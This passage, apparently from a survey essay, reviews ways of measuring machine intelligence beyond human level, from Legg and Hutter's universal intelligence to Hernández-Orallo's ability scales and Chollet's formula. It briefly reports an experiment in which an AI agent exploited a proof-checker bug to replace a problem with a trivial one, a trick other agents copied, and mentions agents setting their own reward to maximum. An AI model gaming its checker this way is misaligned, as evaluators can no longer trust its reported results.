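The reference machine is the weakest part of the definition. A program that is short on one machine may be long on another, so K depends on the choice of machine. Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities 2 and 5 on machine 1, and 5 and 2 on machine 2.

| Agent | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score on machine 1 | Score on machine 2 |
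|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.156 | 0.266 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.178 | 0.047 |

On machine 1, agent A scores 0.5 × 1/4 + 1.0 × 1/32, or 0.156, which is less than B's score. On machine 2, the two weights are swapped and A scores much higher than B, although the agents and their rewards are the same.

The invariance theorem limits this problem for Kolmogorov complexity. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it first loads a translation program, so changing the machine changes K by at most the length of that program. In the example, K changes by only three bits. But K is in the exponent, so each weight changes by a factor of 8, and the ratio between the two weights changes by a factor of 64. A translation program of 100 bits, about as long as 12 typed characters, could change a weight by a factor of about 10^30. The theorem therefore guarantees that two machines assign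 roughly the same complexity to an environment, but not that they rank agents in the same order.

Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of reference machine can push AIXI's score close to zero. Suppose AIXI, with its usual prior, begins by choosing "left". An examiner can then build a reference machine with a very short program for an environment that permanently gives no reward if the first move is "left" and full reward if it is anything else. If that environment has 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with "right" scores at least 0.99.

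The choice of reference machine can also favour weak agents. Any program can get nearly the highest possible score under some reference machine, and Leike and Hutter point out that this includes a program that does nothing. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

#### Can a better choice of machine solve the problem?

Such reference machines are contrived, and the natural response is to exclude them. Legg and Hutter had suggested using only simple machines, and expected that switching between them would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. But deciding which machines are simple already requires a machine on which to measure simplicity. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to solve this problem by looking at how easily machines can imitate one another. He wanted to find a stable set of probabilities for all machines, but Leike and Hutter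 report that no such set exists.

Another proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine using a short translation program, and that the standard machine can imitate using a similarly short one. This moves the arbitrary choice to the standard machine. It also fails to exclude some of the worst cases. One of Leike and Hutter's bad machines needs only about seven extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The extra length the standard machine needs to imitate the bad one depends mostly on how complicated the favoured behaviour is, so it is small when that behaviour is doing nothing.

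In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) suggest that very powerful agents will do well on any machine if they can practise on sample environments before the test. Practice would probably help AIXI in the example above, because it could learn that "left" gives no reward and try something else. It would help less if the agent's own starting beliefs came from a bad machine. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic" version of AIXI that is convinced that any departure from a particular routine leads to zero reward forever. As long as the routine gives a little reward, the agent never tries anything else, so it never finds out that it is wrong. If the routine predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly, dogmatic AIXI sticks to it and does worse than random guessing.

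None of these replies identifies a unique machine, so I would treat the machine as part of the test, much as an Elo rating depends on the pool of players. An examiner can announce the machine in advance, and anyone can check whether a ranking stays the same with another reasonable machine.

People then choose the machine. Their choice influences the measure but doesn't impose a human ceiling, because it doesn't limit how well an agent can do in the environments that the machine weights most heavily.

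Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) mention in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, that an examiner could choose the reference machine deliberately. A machine on which relevant tasks have short programs would give those tasks more weight without excluding any others. That would answer critics who see no point in averaging over every computable world when machines have to work in this one, but it would make the score depend on someone's view of what is relevant.

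### Other objections

#### Nobody can compute the score

An examiner looking for the shortest program for an environment would have to rule out every shorter one. However long the examiner waits, some of those programs will still be running, and no general method can determine whether they will ever stop. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition and a test are different things. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any pattern. No finite set of checks can prove that a sequence fits the definition, but the checks are useful, and their purpose is clear from the definition.

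A practical test can replace Kolmogorov complexity, K, with something computable. Legg and Hutter mention Levin complexity and the Speed Prior, which both account for a program's running time as well as its length. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber also consider restricting E, the set of environments, to a narrower class. Both changes make a test possible, but the test then measures something slightly different from universal intelligence.

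#### Simple environments count too much

The mathematician Samuel Alexander objects in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet performance in those at or below 100 almost completely determines the score. This matters for comparing superhuman systems because if two agents both do as well as possible in all the simple environments, their scores can differ only through the complex ones, each of which has a tiny weight.

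Universal intelligence is biased toward simple environments, but less than the weight of a single environment suggests, because the number of environments also matters. One environment of complexity 101 hardly counts, but a very large number of them could add up. When Legg and Veness generated random programs for their test, almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more.

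*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. If two explanations fit the data equally well, the data give no reason to prefer either, so preferring the simpler one is an additional assumption.

The measure needs some assumption of this kind. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no method does better than any other on average if every possible problem counts equally. Legg and Hutter answer that these theorems don't apply because their measure weights problems unequally. That is correct, but the ranking of agents then depends partly on the weights, which depend on the reference machine.

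#### Reward is the only goal

Legg and Hutter argue that almost any task fits their framework, because the environment can give a reward for winning a game or solving a puzzle. They acknowledge a problem in the real world, where rewards such as pleasure and pain arise inside the agent. An agent with full control over its own reward could set it to the maximum, which they compare to a person taking drugs. Their solution is a separate goal system that observes the world and gives the agent rewards.

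Rewards are easy to program for a game, but an essay test needs a program that rewards better essays more. If that program can't distinguish a good essay from an excellent one, the test has a grader ceiling. The set E contains every computable method of scoring essays, including excellent methods, but the formula doesn't identify which those are.

An agent's score also doesn't depend on how it earns its reward. An agent that looks up every answer in an impossibly large table would score as high as one that works the answers out. Legg and Hutter accept this because they care only about what a system can do. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. The AI researcher François Chollet disagrees and defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

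#### One number for everything

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that adding up rewards across environments assumes the rewards are comparable. For example, full reward counts as 1 before weighting in both a coin game and a simulated economy. Genewein and colleagues accept part of this criticism, acknowledging that two agents with similar scores below the maximum may be good at quite different things.

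Alexander avoids the sum by treating environments as voters in an election between two agents. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, and a mathematical device called an ultrafilter turns the infinitely many votes into a result. The method compares agents without scoring them, but it is even harder to compute than universal intelligence, which makes it impractical as a test.

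### Hibbard's ladder of harder and harder opponents

In 2011, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a different remedy for the bias towards simple environments. He arranged environments in levels of increasing difficulty and scored an agent by the highest level it could pass, so easy environments add nothing to the score once the agent has mastered them.

The environments are opponents in a guessing game. In every round the opponent, called an evader, picks 0 or 1, and the agent tries to predict which. The agent beats an evader if, from some round onwards, it always predicts correctly. Each level allows the evaders more computing time than the last, and an agent passes a level only if it beats every evader in it. An evader with enough time can simulate the agent, work out its next guess and pick the opposite, so an agent with limited computing time will fail at some level.

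The scale has no highest level. However, Hibbard took the time limits from an endless list of mathematical functions that a program can work through. A slow enough agent could try possible evaders one by one until it found one that fitted everything so far, and so would eventually beat every evader on every level. All such agents would have the same infinite score, so the measure could not distinguish them.

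Alexander and Hibbard returned to the idea in 2021. They argued that an agent should be judged by the growth rate of the defeated evaders' running times, and that the original list is only one, somewhat arbitrary, way to measure that growth. If the list were in a different order, the same agent could be on a different level. They developed versions using other ways of comparing growth, including the "big O" notation that computer scientists use to classify algorithms by speed. Some of these versions sort agents into classes instead of giving each one a number.

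These measures have no maximum, but they test only a very narrow task. They also cannot be applied exactly, because no finite number of correct guesses proves that an agent will never make another mistake.

### Attempts to compute it

#### A test made of random programs

In 2011, Legg and Veness built the first direct approximation of universal intelligence, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Their reference machine was a version of BF, a minimal programming language with eight instructions. Each environment is a program made of random instructions, and the agent interacts with it for a fixed number of rounds. The AIQ is the agent's average reward over many such programs.

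This procedure avoids computing K. Each additional bit halves a program's chance of being drawn, so shorter programs automatically count more. The software discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in any round, including any that would never stop. About 90% of the programs stayed within the limit. The software also ran each program a second time with all rewards reversed, so that a random agent has an AIQ of zero.

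Most agents faced 10,000 programs. In the longest tests, of 100,000 rounds per program, they finished in the order Legg and Veness had expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by one that tracked only the average reward of each action, then three versions of Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, and finally MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. MC-AIXI learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter tests. Its score rose consistently when it had more time to plan.

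The ranking stayed much the same when Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols the machine could use or swapped the order of its outputs. This is some evidence that ordinary changes to the reference machine distort the measure less than contrived ones do, but every machine they tested was a version of BF. They described their results as a single data point and called for tests on other machines.

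The experiment also showed that the examiner doesn't have to understand a task or be able to solve it, which is an advantage of this approach. Programs of about 30 symbols already produced environments that looked incomprehensible to Legg and Veness, but the computer could still run them and add up the rewards. The test doesn't show whether success in such environments correlates with anything people want from an intelligent machine.

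#### Tests based on compression

More recent tests drop the interaction but still use Kolmogorov complexity. They rely on the close link between compression and prediction, because a system that can predict what comes next in a file needs fewer bits to store it. In the 1990s, Hernández-Orallo's C-test had already used sequences of known complexity.

In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) show a language model a sequence of numbers and ask for the shortest program that prints it. One of their examples has 74 numbers, which take up 592 bits. The standard compression program gzip can't shorten it, because the numbers rarely repeat. But parts of the sequence rise in steps of 1, 3 or 5, and a program that uses these patterns takes only 320 bits. A model gets no credit for compression unless its program prints the exact sequence.

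The tests used recordings of speech, Wikipedia text, human DNA and sequences from randomly generated programs. On the natural data, programs written by Llama-3.1-405B failed to reproduce the sequence 78% of the time, and those written by GPT-4o failed 40% of the time. GPT-4o also failed on roughly half of the artificial sequences, although these followed clear rules. Both models date from 2024, so the figures don't indicate how current systems would do.

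A much smaller model did better on the artificial sequences after training on a million examples from the same generator, but it struggled with real data. A high score on generated puzzles can therefore reflect familiarity with the generator.

Yoran and colleagues argue that their test cannot saturate by definition, because Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable and so the search for shorter programs never ends. This claim is too strong for any fixed set of sequences. Each sequence has a shortest program, even if nobody can prove which one it is, and two systems that both find it will tie. Speech recordings also contain noise that no program can compress. If scores stopped improving, examiners could not tell whether the systems or the data had reached their limit. Yoran and colleagues also propose switching to longer sequences whenever the current ones become too easy, which is a better answer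 to saturation.

SuperARC (2026) also uses Kolmogorov complexity to set the difficulty of its tasks. Genewein and colleagues describe it as generating tasks at chosen levels of complexity, and see it as a possible route to tests that keep working above human level. Any test based on continuing sequences has to avoid ambiguous sequences, because if two continuations are about equally simple, a system may lose points for an answer as good as the official one. The C-test avoided this by using only sequences with one explanation clearly simpler than the others.

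#### "From AGI to ASI"

Almost twenty years after the original definition, Genewein and colleagues use universal intelligence to think about what lies beyond human level. They describe a continuous scale from present systems through artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI) to AIXI. They stress that they don't mean the score literally, and they define AGI and ASI by comparison with people. An AGI matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and an ASI reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology.

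That standard is very high but still human, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark based on it would be completely impractical. They also warn against comparing AIXI with a finished language model. AIXI is a learning method that starts with no data, so a fair comparison would be between AIXI and a model's design and training procedure, or between the finished model and a version of AIXI that has seen the same training data.

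AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself incomputable, so it cannot represent a world that contains AIXI or another agent like it. Genewein and colleagues cite recent work that extends the theory of AIXI to such cases. Programs that approximate AIXI improve with more computing power, but the simplest versions need rapidly growing amounts of it to keep improving steadily.

Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows how to design a finite, practical benchmark for general superhuman intelligence. Their candidates include competitive games between AI systems, tests that other AI systems design, and compression. They caution that predicting human-written text will not usefully distinguish between superhuman systems, so a compression test would need data from other sources.

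Automatic marking also has to withstand systems that look for its weaknesses. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread to other agents. Compression is harder to cheat at, because the marker only has to run the program and compare its output with the original. But in 2007 Legg and Hutter doubted that a powerful compressor would easily become a general-purpose AI, and they preferred tests in which the agent has to act.

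## Hernández-Orallo's ability scales

Universal intelligence adds up an agent's rewards over countless environments, so the total doesn't show which problems the agent can solve. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, has worked since the 1990s on scores that do show this. Each score is a level of difficulty, just as a high jumper's result is the height of the bar rather than the percentage of successful jumps.

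### Performance and ability

Hernández-Orallo's survey *AI Evaluation* (2014) separates two ways of testing a machine. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well it does one job, such as translating text. Ability-oriented evaluation gathers evidence of what it can do, or learn to do, across many jobs. A buyer can test a translation program on translation, but users will give a general-purpose system jobs that no examiner thought of. Hernández-Orallo developed the distinction in 2017 in a paper, *Evaluation in Artificial Intelligence*, and a book, *The Measure of All Minds*.

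John Burden's *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) explains the difference using mazes. Suppose an agent solves almost every maze up to 20 squares wide and almost no wider ones. It scores about 90% on a test where 90 of the 100 mazes are within that width, and about 10% on a test where only 10 are. Its ability is about 20 squares in both tests.

This works only if difficulty is a property of the maze itself. If examiners defined a hard maze as one that most programs fail, an old program's ability would appear to drop whenever better programs came out. Legg and Hutter saw the same problem in IQ scores.

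*Just aware enough* (2026) objects that real systems don't divide neatly into specialised ones to test on tasks and general ones to test on abilities. Testing either kind only on tasks can reward isolated successes without showing whether the system copes when conditions change. The 2014 survey had already allowed for a gradual transition from narrow classes of tasks to very broad ones.

### The C-test

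In the C-test, Hernández-Orallo's first ability test, the test taker continues sequences of letters. The sequence a, d, g, j continues with m because each letter is three places after the last. A harder sequence, a, a, z, c, y, e, x, alternates between one that runs backwards (a, z, y, x) and one that skips every other letter (a, c, e), so the next letter is g.

The difficulty of a sequence is its Levin complexity, which is the lowest possible value, over all programs that print the sequence, of

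Kt = program length in bits + log₂(number of steps the program runs)

A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a score of 20 + log₂ 1,024 = 30. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this quantity is computable. Once an examiner has found a program with a score of 30, the examiner can abandon any other program as soon as its score passes 30, so programs that never stop are no longer a problem. On this scale, the first sequence has a complexity of 9 and the second 12.

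To build the test, the examiner generates sequences, computes their complexity, throws out ambiguous ones and sorts the rest into levels. The score is the sum of the subject's success at each level. The examiner doesn't have to try the sequences on people to find out how hard they are, and the generator can produce sequences too hard for any person.

The C-test's weakness is that continuing sequences is a narrow skill. In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a fairly simple program that did well on IQ tests, and it could have done well on a C-test for the same reasons. The psychologist Douglas Detterman later challenged AI researchers to try their programs on IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012). They also rejected chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as measures of machine intelligence, because both are too specific.

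### The anytime intelligence test

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) replaced the sequences with interactive environments like those of Legg and Hutter. They wanted one test for animals, people and machines, including machines far more able than people. The examiner may know nothing about the subject in advance, not even whether it needs a microsecond or a minute to act.

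Their solution adapts to the subject:

1. The examiner starts with a very simple environment and a very short time limit.
2. The subject acts until the time runs out, and the examiner works out its average reward, which lies between −1 and 1.
3. If the average is positive, the next environment is more complex. If it is negative, the next one is simpler.
4. The time limit grows, and the examiner repeats the procedure with an environment the subject hasn't met.

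The test is called "anytime" because the examiner can stop it at any time and still get a score. A longer test gives a better estimate, because the complexity of the tasks settles around the level the subject can just manage.

In each environment, random behaviour must earn zero reward on average, so that any positive reward is a sign of ability. No action may trap the subject in a state where its choices no longer matter, which rules out the reward-free environment that lowers every agent's universal intelligence.

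A program generates the environments, so a superhuman subject would keep moving up to more complex ones. The test therefore has no item ceiling in principle, provided that more complex environments require more ability.

### People against a simple learning program

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, tested a simplified version on 20 people from a university department and on Q-learning, the standard reward-learning method that Legg and Veness also used, in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011). They left out the adaptive part and gave each subject seven environments of increasing size.

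Each environment had three to nine connected cells. Two characters called Good and Evil moved between the cells in a repeating pattern, with Good leaving positive rewards and Evil leaving negative ones. The subject had to work out which was which and follow Good. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, and the test took 350 moves, or roughly 20 minutes.

Q-learning earned an average reward of 0.259 and the people earned 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test had failed to capture the real difference between it and a person.

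The set-up favoured Q-learning to some extent. The experimenters tried 400 combinations of settings and kept the best. They also reset the program between environments, while people carried over whatever they had just learned. And twenty people are too few to rule out a modest difference. But they were researchers, teachers and doctoral students, and a valid test of general intelligence should have put them well ahead of a small program that can't read.

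Insa-Cabrera and colleagues mainly blamed the choice of environments. When simple programs are drawn most often, most of the resulting patterns are simple, and even a complex pattern can give the subject nothing to interact with. Good and Evil never reacted to the subject. The experimenters suggested using environments that reward social skills and knowledge built up over time.

Complexity predicted difficulty only weakly. Its correlation with reward was −0.444 for Q-learning and −0.257 for people, so it accounted for about 20% of the variation in Q-learning's rewards and 7% in people's. Complexity is a poor basis for comparing the two because it explains so little of the human results.

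### Eighteen demand scales

In the modern form of the idea, difficulty is still a property of the task, but a language model estimates it by reading the question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which Hernández-Orallo also co-authored, splits difficulty into 18 demands. A version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

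Eleven of the scales cover cognitive abilities, including attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and the ability to model other people's minds. Five more cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the formal sciences. The remaining two cover features that make a question harder without requiring more of any particular ability. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the question, or one like it, appeared in a model's training data. Volume is the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. For example, ten easy sums are harder to get right than one, but they require no better grasp of arithmetic.

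Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+". A written rubric describes every level and gives three example questions. In a classic test of social understanding, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the subject has to say where Sally will look. This question might be level 4 for modelling minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Each question also has a separate score from 0 to 100 for how hard it is to guess, which is 75 for a question with four answer options.

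Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. People needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale, so the same work would have taken them roughly 3,000 to 6,000 hours.

To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 questions, with three of them rating each question, and settled large disagreements by discussion. Before the discussion, their agreement with one another averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86. This is good evidence that people and the model apply the rubrics in the same way. It doesn't show that the levels are the right distance apart, and Zhou and colleagues say there is no ground truth for them.

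The ratings also show what existing benchmarks measure. In a later note, the researchers, writing as the ADeLe Team after their annotated test battery, compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with those they actually measured. The highest overlap was 40%, for the science benchmark SciBench, and nine benchmarks had no overlap.

### Reading an ability off a curve

To measure one ability, Zhou and colleagues use only questions that demand it at least as much as any other ability. They calculate a model's success rate at each level of demand and fit a logistic curve to the results. The model's score is the level at which its chance of success is one half.

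On natural science, for example, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 and answered 62% of the 3,785 relevant questions correctly. Adding level-5 questions would lower that percentage but, as with the mazes, not the ability.

The 18 abilities form a profile. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 facing a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is below the level the question demands, and its strength in the third doesn't help. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, they complain that many published "capability" charts show only average scores by topic. A score can count as a capability only if the evaluation accounts for question difficulty.

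Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues tested 15 models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1, released in 2024. Larger models mostly scored higher on knowledge. Models that reason step by step before answering were better at logic and mathematics. They were also better at picking out relevant information and at modelling other minds, although only about 300 questions tested the latter.

The profile of one model doesn't depend on which other models were tested. The ADeLe Team contrast this with methods that infer abilities from differences between models. Different studies using those methods have found one, two or three basic abilities. If every current model has a particular ability, that ability causes no differences between them, so those methods will miss it. The ADeLe Team make a similar complaint about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

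### Predicting new tasks

If the 18 scales describe real demands, they should help predict which questions a model will get right. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor on the demand levels and the guessing number. They compared it with a predictor that used a standard numerical summary of the question's words and with a fine-tuned Llama model given the full question.

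The table gives the chance that a predictor rates a question the model answered correctly above one the model answered incorrectly. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Summary of words | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
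| Questions from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the predictor based on demand levels only matches the fine-tuned model, though it took seconds to train instead of 300 hours. It does better on unfamiliar material, where a measure of ability should be better than a record of past scores. It also gave more accurate probabilities than the other two predictors.

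Prediction was worse for some of the strongest models. On new benchmarks the figure was 0.826 for GPT-4o but only 0.710 for o1. Zhou and colleagues put this down partly to a lack of hard questions. The attention scale had only 19 questions at level 5, and the scale for identifying relevant information had only 23. o1 answered 84% of the whole battery correctly, which left few failures to learn from.

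Zhou and colleagues say their scales "do not saturate". This is true of the scales, which have no highest level, but the hardest items in the battery are near level 5. Their curve fitting partly hides this limit, because they add an artificial point to every fit, with zero success at level 20, and give it half the total weight. If a system answered everything up to level 5 correctly, its curve would have to fall somewhere between 5 and 20, but the results would not determine where, so an ability of 8 would fit about as well as one of 15.

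### Calibrating levels to the world's population

Abilities of 4.3 in natural science and 4.3 in logic are comparable only if the levels mean the same thing on both scales. Zhou and colleagues tied the levels to the human population. They noticed that their knowledge levels roughly matched stages of education, from elementary school to graduate study, and that about one person in 10^(l−1) could answer a typical question at level l. They used this ratio as a rule of thumb for all the scales.

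They also gave a stricter definition, in which a random group of 10^l people has a 95% chance of containing at least one who succeeds. This means about 3 in 10^l people succeed. At level 5, that is 3 in 100,000, compared with 10 in 100,000 under the rule of thumb.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to replace the rule of thumb with data. If p is the share of the world's population that would answer a question correctly under exam conditions, its level is

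L = −log_B(p)

or, put differently, one person in B^L succeeds. With B = 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Hernández-Orallo's team took results from school tests, reasoning tests and a British health study, then asked language models to estimate what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly. For example, 19% of students correctly answered a question about a man's walking speed in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The model has to adjust that figure to cover everyone in the world, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and health. If its estimate is 10%, the question is at level 1.

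Romero and colleagues checked the method by giving the language models the results of a subgroup, such as younger people, and having them estimate the result for everyone who took the test. On a set of reasoning questions, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true results was around 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unconverted results had a correlation of about 0.83, so on this more varied test the models made the ordering of the questions less accurate. The check also covers only people who took the test, and there are no results for the rest of the world.

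The calibration shows how uneven the original scales are. Romero and colleagues fitted a separate base B to each group of scales. The last column of the table gives the level at which one living person would be expected to succeed, assuming a world population of 8.3 billion.

| Scale | Base B | People who succeed at level 5 | Level that one living person reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1 in 34 million | 6.6 |
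| Attention | 17 | 1 in 1.4 million | 8.1 |
| Original assumption | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.9 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 1 in 13,500 | 12.0 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 3,450 | 14.0 |

For comprehension and spatial reasoning, the base was close to 1. Since 1 to any power is 1, the annotated level had almost no relation to how many people succeeded. For modelling other minds, questions with higher levels were easier for people, probably because there were too few of them for a reliable estimate.

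These figures are rough, but they show that the same level could be rarer on one scale than on another. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) also uses rubrics that run from what most adults can do to what a small minority can, but it does not assume that level 4 on one scale matches level 4 on another. This is safer until better human data exist.

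Both Zhou and colleagues and Romero and colleagues call the result a ratio scale. It has a natural zero, where everyone succeeds, and doubling the level always squares the share of people who succeed, from 1 in 100 at level 2 to 1 in 10,000 at level 4. But the levels measure how rare success is among people, so a system at level 4 isn't necessarily twice as able as one at level 2.

### Levels above every living person

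With B = 10, level 10 means that one person in ten billion succeeds. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so the expected number who can answer such a question is 0.83, and there may be one or none. At level 12 the expected number is 0.0083. Somewhat more than 100 billion people have ever lived, and including them all would raise the limit only to about level 11.

Even testing everyone in the world could not place questions above this limit. If one person in 8.3 billion succeeds, the question is at level 9.9. If nobody does, p is zero and the formula gives an infinite level. Every question that no living person can answer would therefore have the same level, although some might be far harder than others.

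Direct measurement fails much earlier than that. An examiner would have to test 300,000 people to find about three who can answer a level-5 question, and 300 million to find about three who can answer a level-8 question.

A level of 12 could still describe an imaginary population of a trillion people with the same spread of abilities as the present one, but this means assuming how quickly success becomes rarer, which no human results could confirm. A statistician could fit a curve to people's heights and calculate how rare a four-metre-tall person would be, but the answer would be meaningless because human bodies can't grow that tall. There may be similar limits on how much a human brain can hold in mind at once.

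Exam conditions also affect the levels. A theorem that took a mathematician seven years to prove has a success rate of practically zero in a three-hour exam, so it would get a very high level, possibly above every living person, even though a person proved it. Such a level would only be above what people can do alone in an exam, which is much less than what they can do with time, colleagues and computers.

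### Who could write and rate the questions

Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric for levels 5 to 10 and above, which raters would apply only to questions already marked 5+. They expect a single ten-level rubric to be too difficult even for the best human and machine raters. They also suggest adding questions from harder benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions.

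That would extend the battery somewhat, but only with questions that their writers could answer. A question near level 10 would need a writer who is among the best few people in the world at the ability it tests, unless a program generated the question.

Raters would also have trouble. Some of the disagreements among the five researchers came from questions outside their expertise. In another check, a researcher looked at 50 ordinary benchmark questions, far below level 10, whose official answers GPT-4o had rated as least accurate. The researcher agreed with GPT-4o on 32% of them, disagreed on 6% and could not tell for 62%.

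A stronger language model could replace GPT-4o as the rater. People could not check its ratings directly, but they could check whether the ratings predict how AI systems perform. If systems that solve half of the level-7 questions usually fail at level 8, the rater has probably put the two groups of questions in the right order. The distance between the levels would still be unknown, because no human results support the claim that ten times fewer people succeed at level 8 than at level 7. Estimating that distance from the results of AI systems would make the scale depend on a changing population of models, which the ADeLe Team want to avoid.

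### Can complexity take over?

Generated tasks like those of the C-test and the anytime test offer a way around this problem. An examiner could use human results on easy questions to set the unit, then extend the scale to harder questions without testing people. Suppose that, across the whole measurable range, a tenth as many people solved a sequence for each 3 bits added to its complexity. Three bits would then equal one level, and the generator could produce questions for level 12 or level 20.

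For this kind of task, complexity removes the item ceiling. Difficulty at level 20 would be well defined even without a well-defined human comparison, and two superhuman systems could get different scores that show which one reached the more complex sequences.

But adding complexity to a task doesn't always make it harder. For example, a machine can copy a long random string without any reasoning. Hernández-Orallo later proposed basing difficulty on the solution instead, so that a task is hard if even its simplest acceptable solution is complex. However, finding the simplest solution requires a search that nobody can carry out for most real tasks.

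The other problem is that each generator measures only its own kind of task. Zhou and colleagues considered calibrating their scales with generated examples, such as reasoning problems with more and more steps, but decided against it because the resulting scales would be too narrow and could not be compared with one another. For example, adding nine steps to a logic puzzle has no obvious equivalent in a test of understanding what another person intends.

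Complexity can therefore extend the scales for logic, arithmetic or attention, where a program can produce a harder question together with its answer. It is much less useful for knowledge, because a program can't write a history question that no historian could answer and also supply the correct answer, unless someone has already found it.

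## Skill-acquisition efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

A difficulty level shows how hard a problem a system can solve, but not how much preparation it needed. A person who masters a new game in ten minutes can reach the same level as a program that needed a million practice games. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, wants to measure that difference in preparation.

### How developers can buy skill

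Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can get a program to almost any level of skill at a single task by writing their own knowledge into it or giving it more training data. He describes a program that stores every situation it has encountered together with a suitable response. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the response. Such a program hardly generalises, but it will eventually play a video game well, because developers can produce unlimited data for the game.

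OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found within days reliable ways to beat it. The program also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

A person's skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so the player must have learned it with a mind that could have learned many other things. That reasoning doesn't work for a machine built only to play chess.

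### The definition and the formula

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a chosen range of tasks. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

- Value is how much the examiner cares about the task. Tasks outside the chosen range have a value of zero.
- Skill is the level of performance that counts as solving the task. In another version of the formula, it is the highest level the system can reach.
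- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system still has to work out, given its built-in knowledge and the simplest program that handles the practice examples. It is zero if that program also passes the test.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains at the start.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during practice, again as a share of the solution.

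Chollet measures these shares with Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 100 bits long. Two systems start with 20 of those bits, and practice can supply another 30. That leaves 50 to work out, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. A fast learner absorbs the 30 bits at once, so its quotient is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. A slow learner needs to see the same information several times, and each repetition counts as experience until the system has absorbed it. If its experience adds up to 80 bits, its quotient is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5.

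A system that needed only five bits in total would work out the other 95 itself and score 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. The formula uses no human results, and Chollet sees no reason to assume that human efficiency is an upper limit.

As with universal intelligence, nobody can compute the score exactly. Chollet presents the formula as a guide to building tests and says that other definitions may be equally valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. The formula also leaves out computing time, energy and the risks of practice, all of which Chollet mentions as possible additions.

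### Why Chollet compares machines with people

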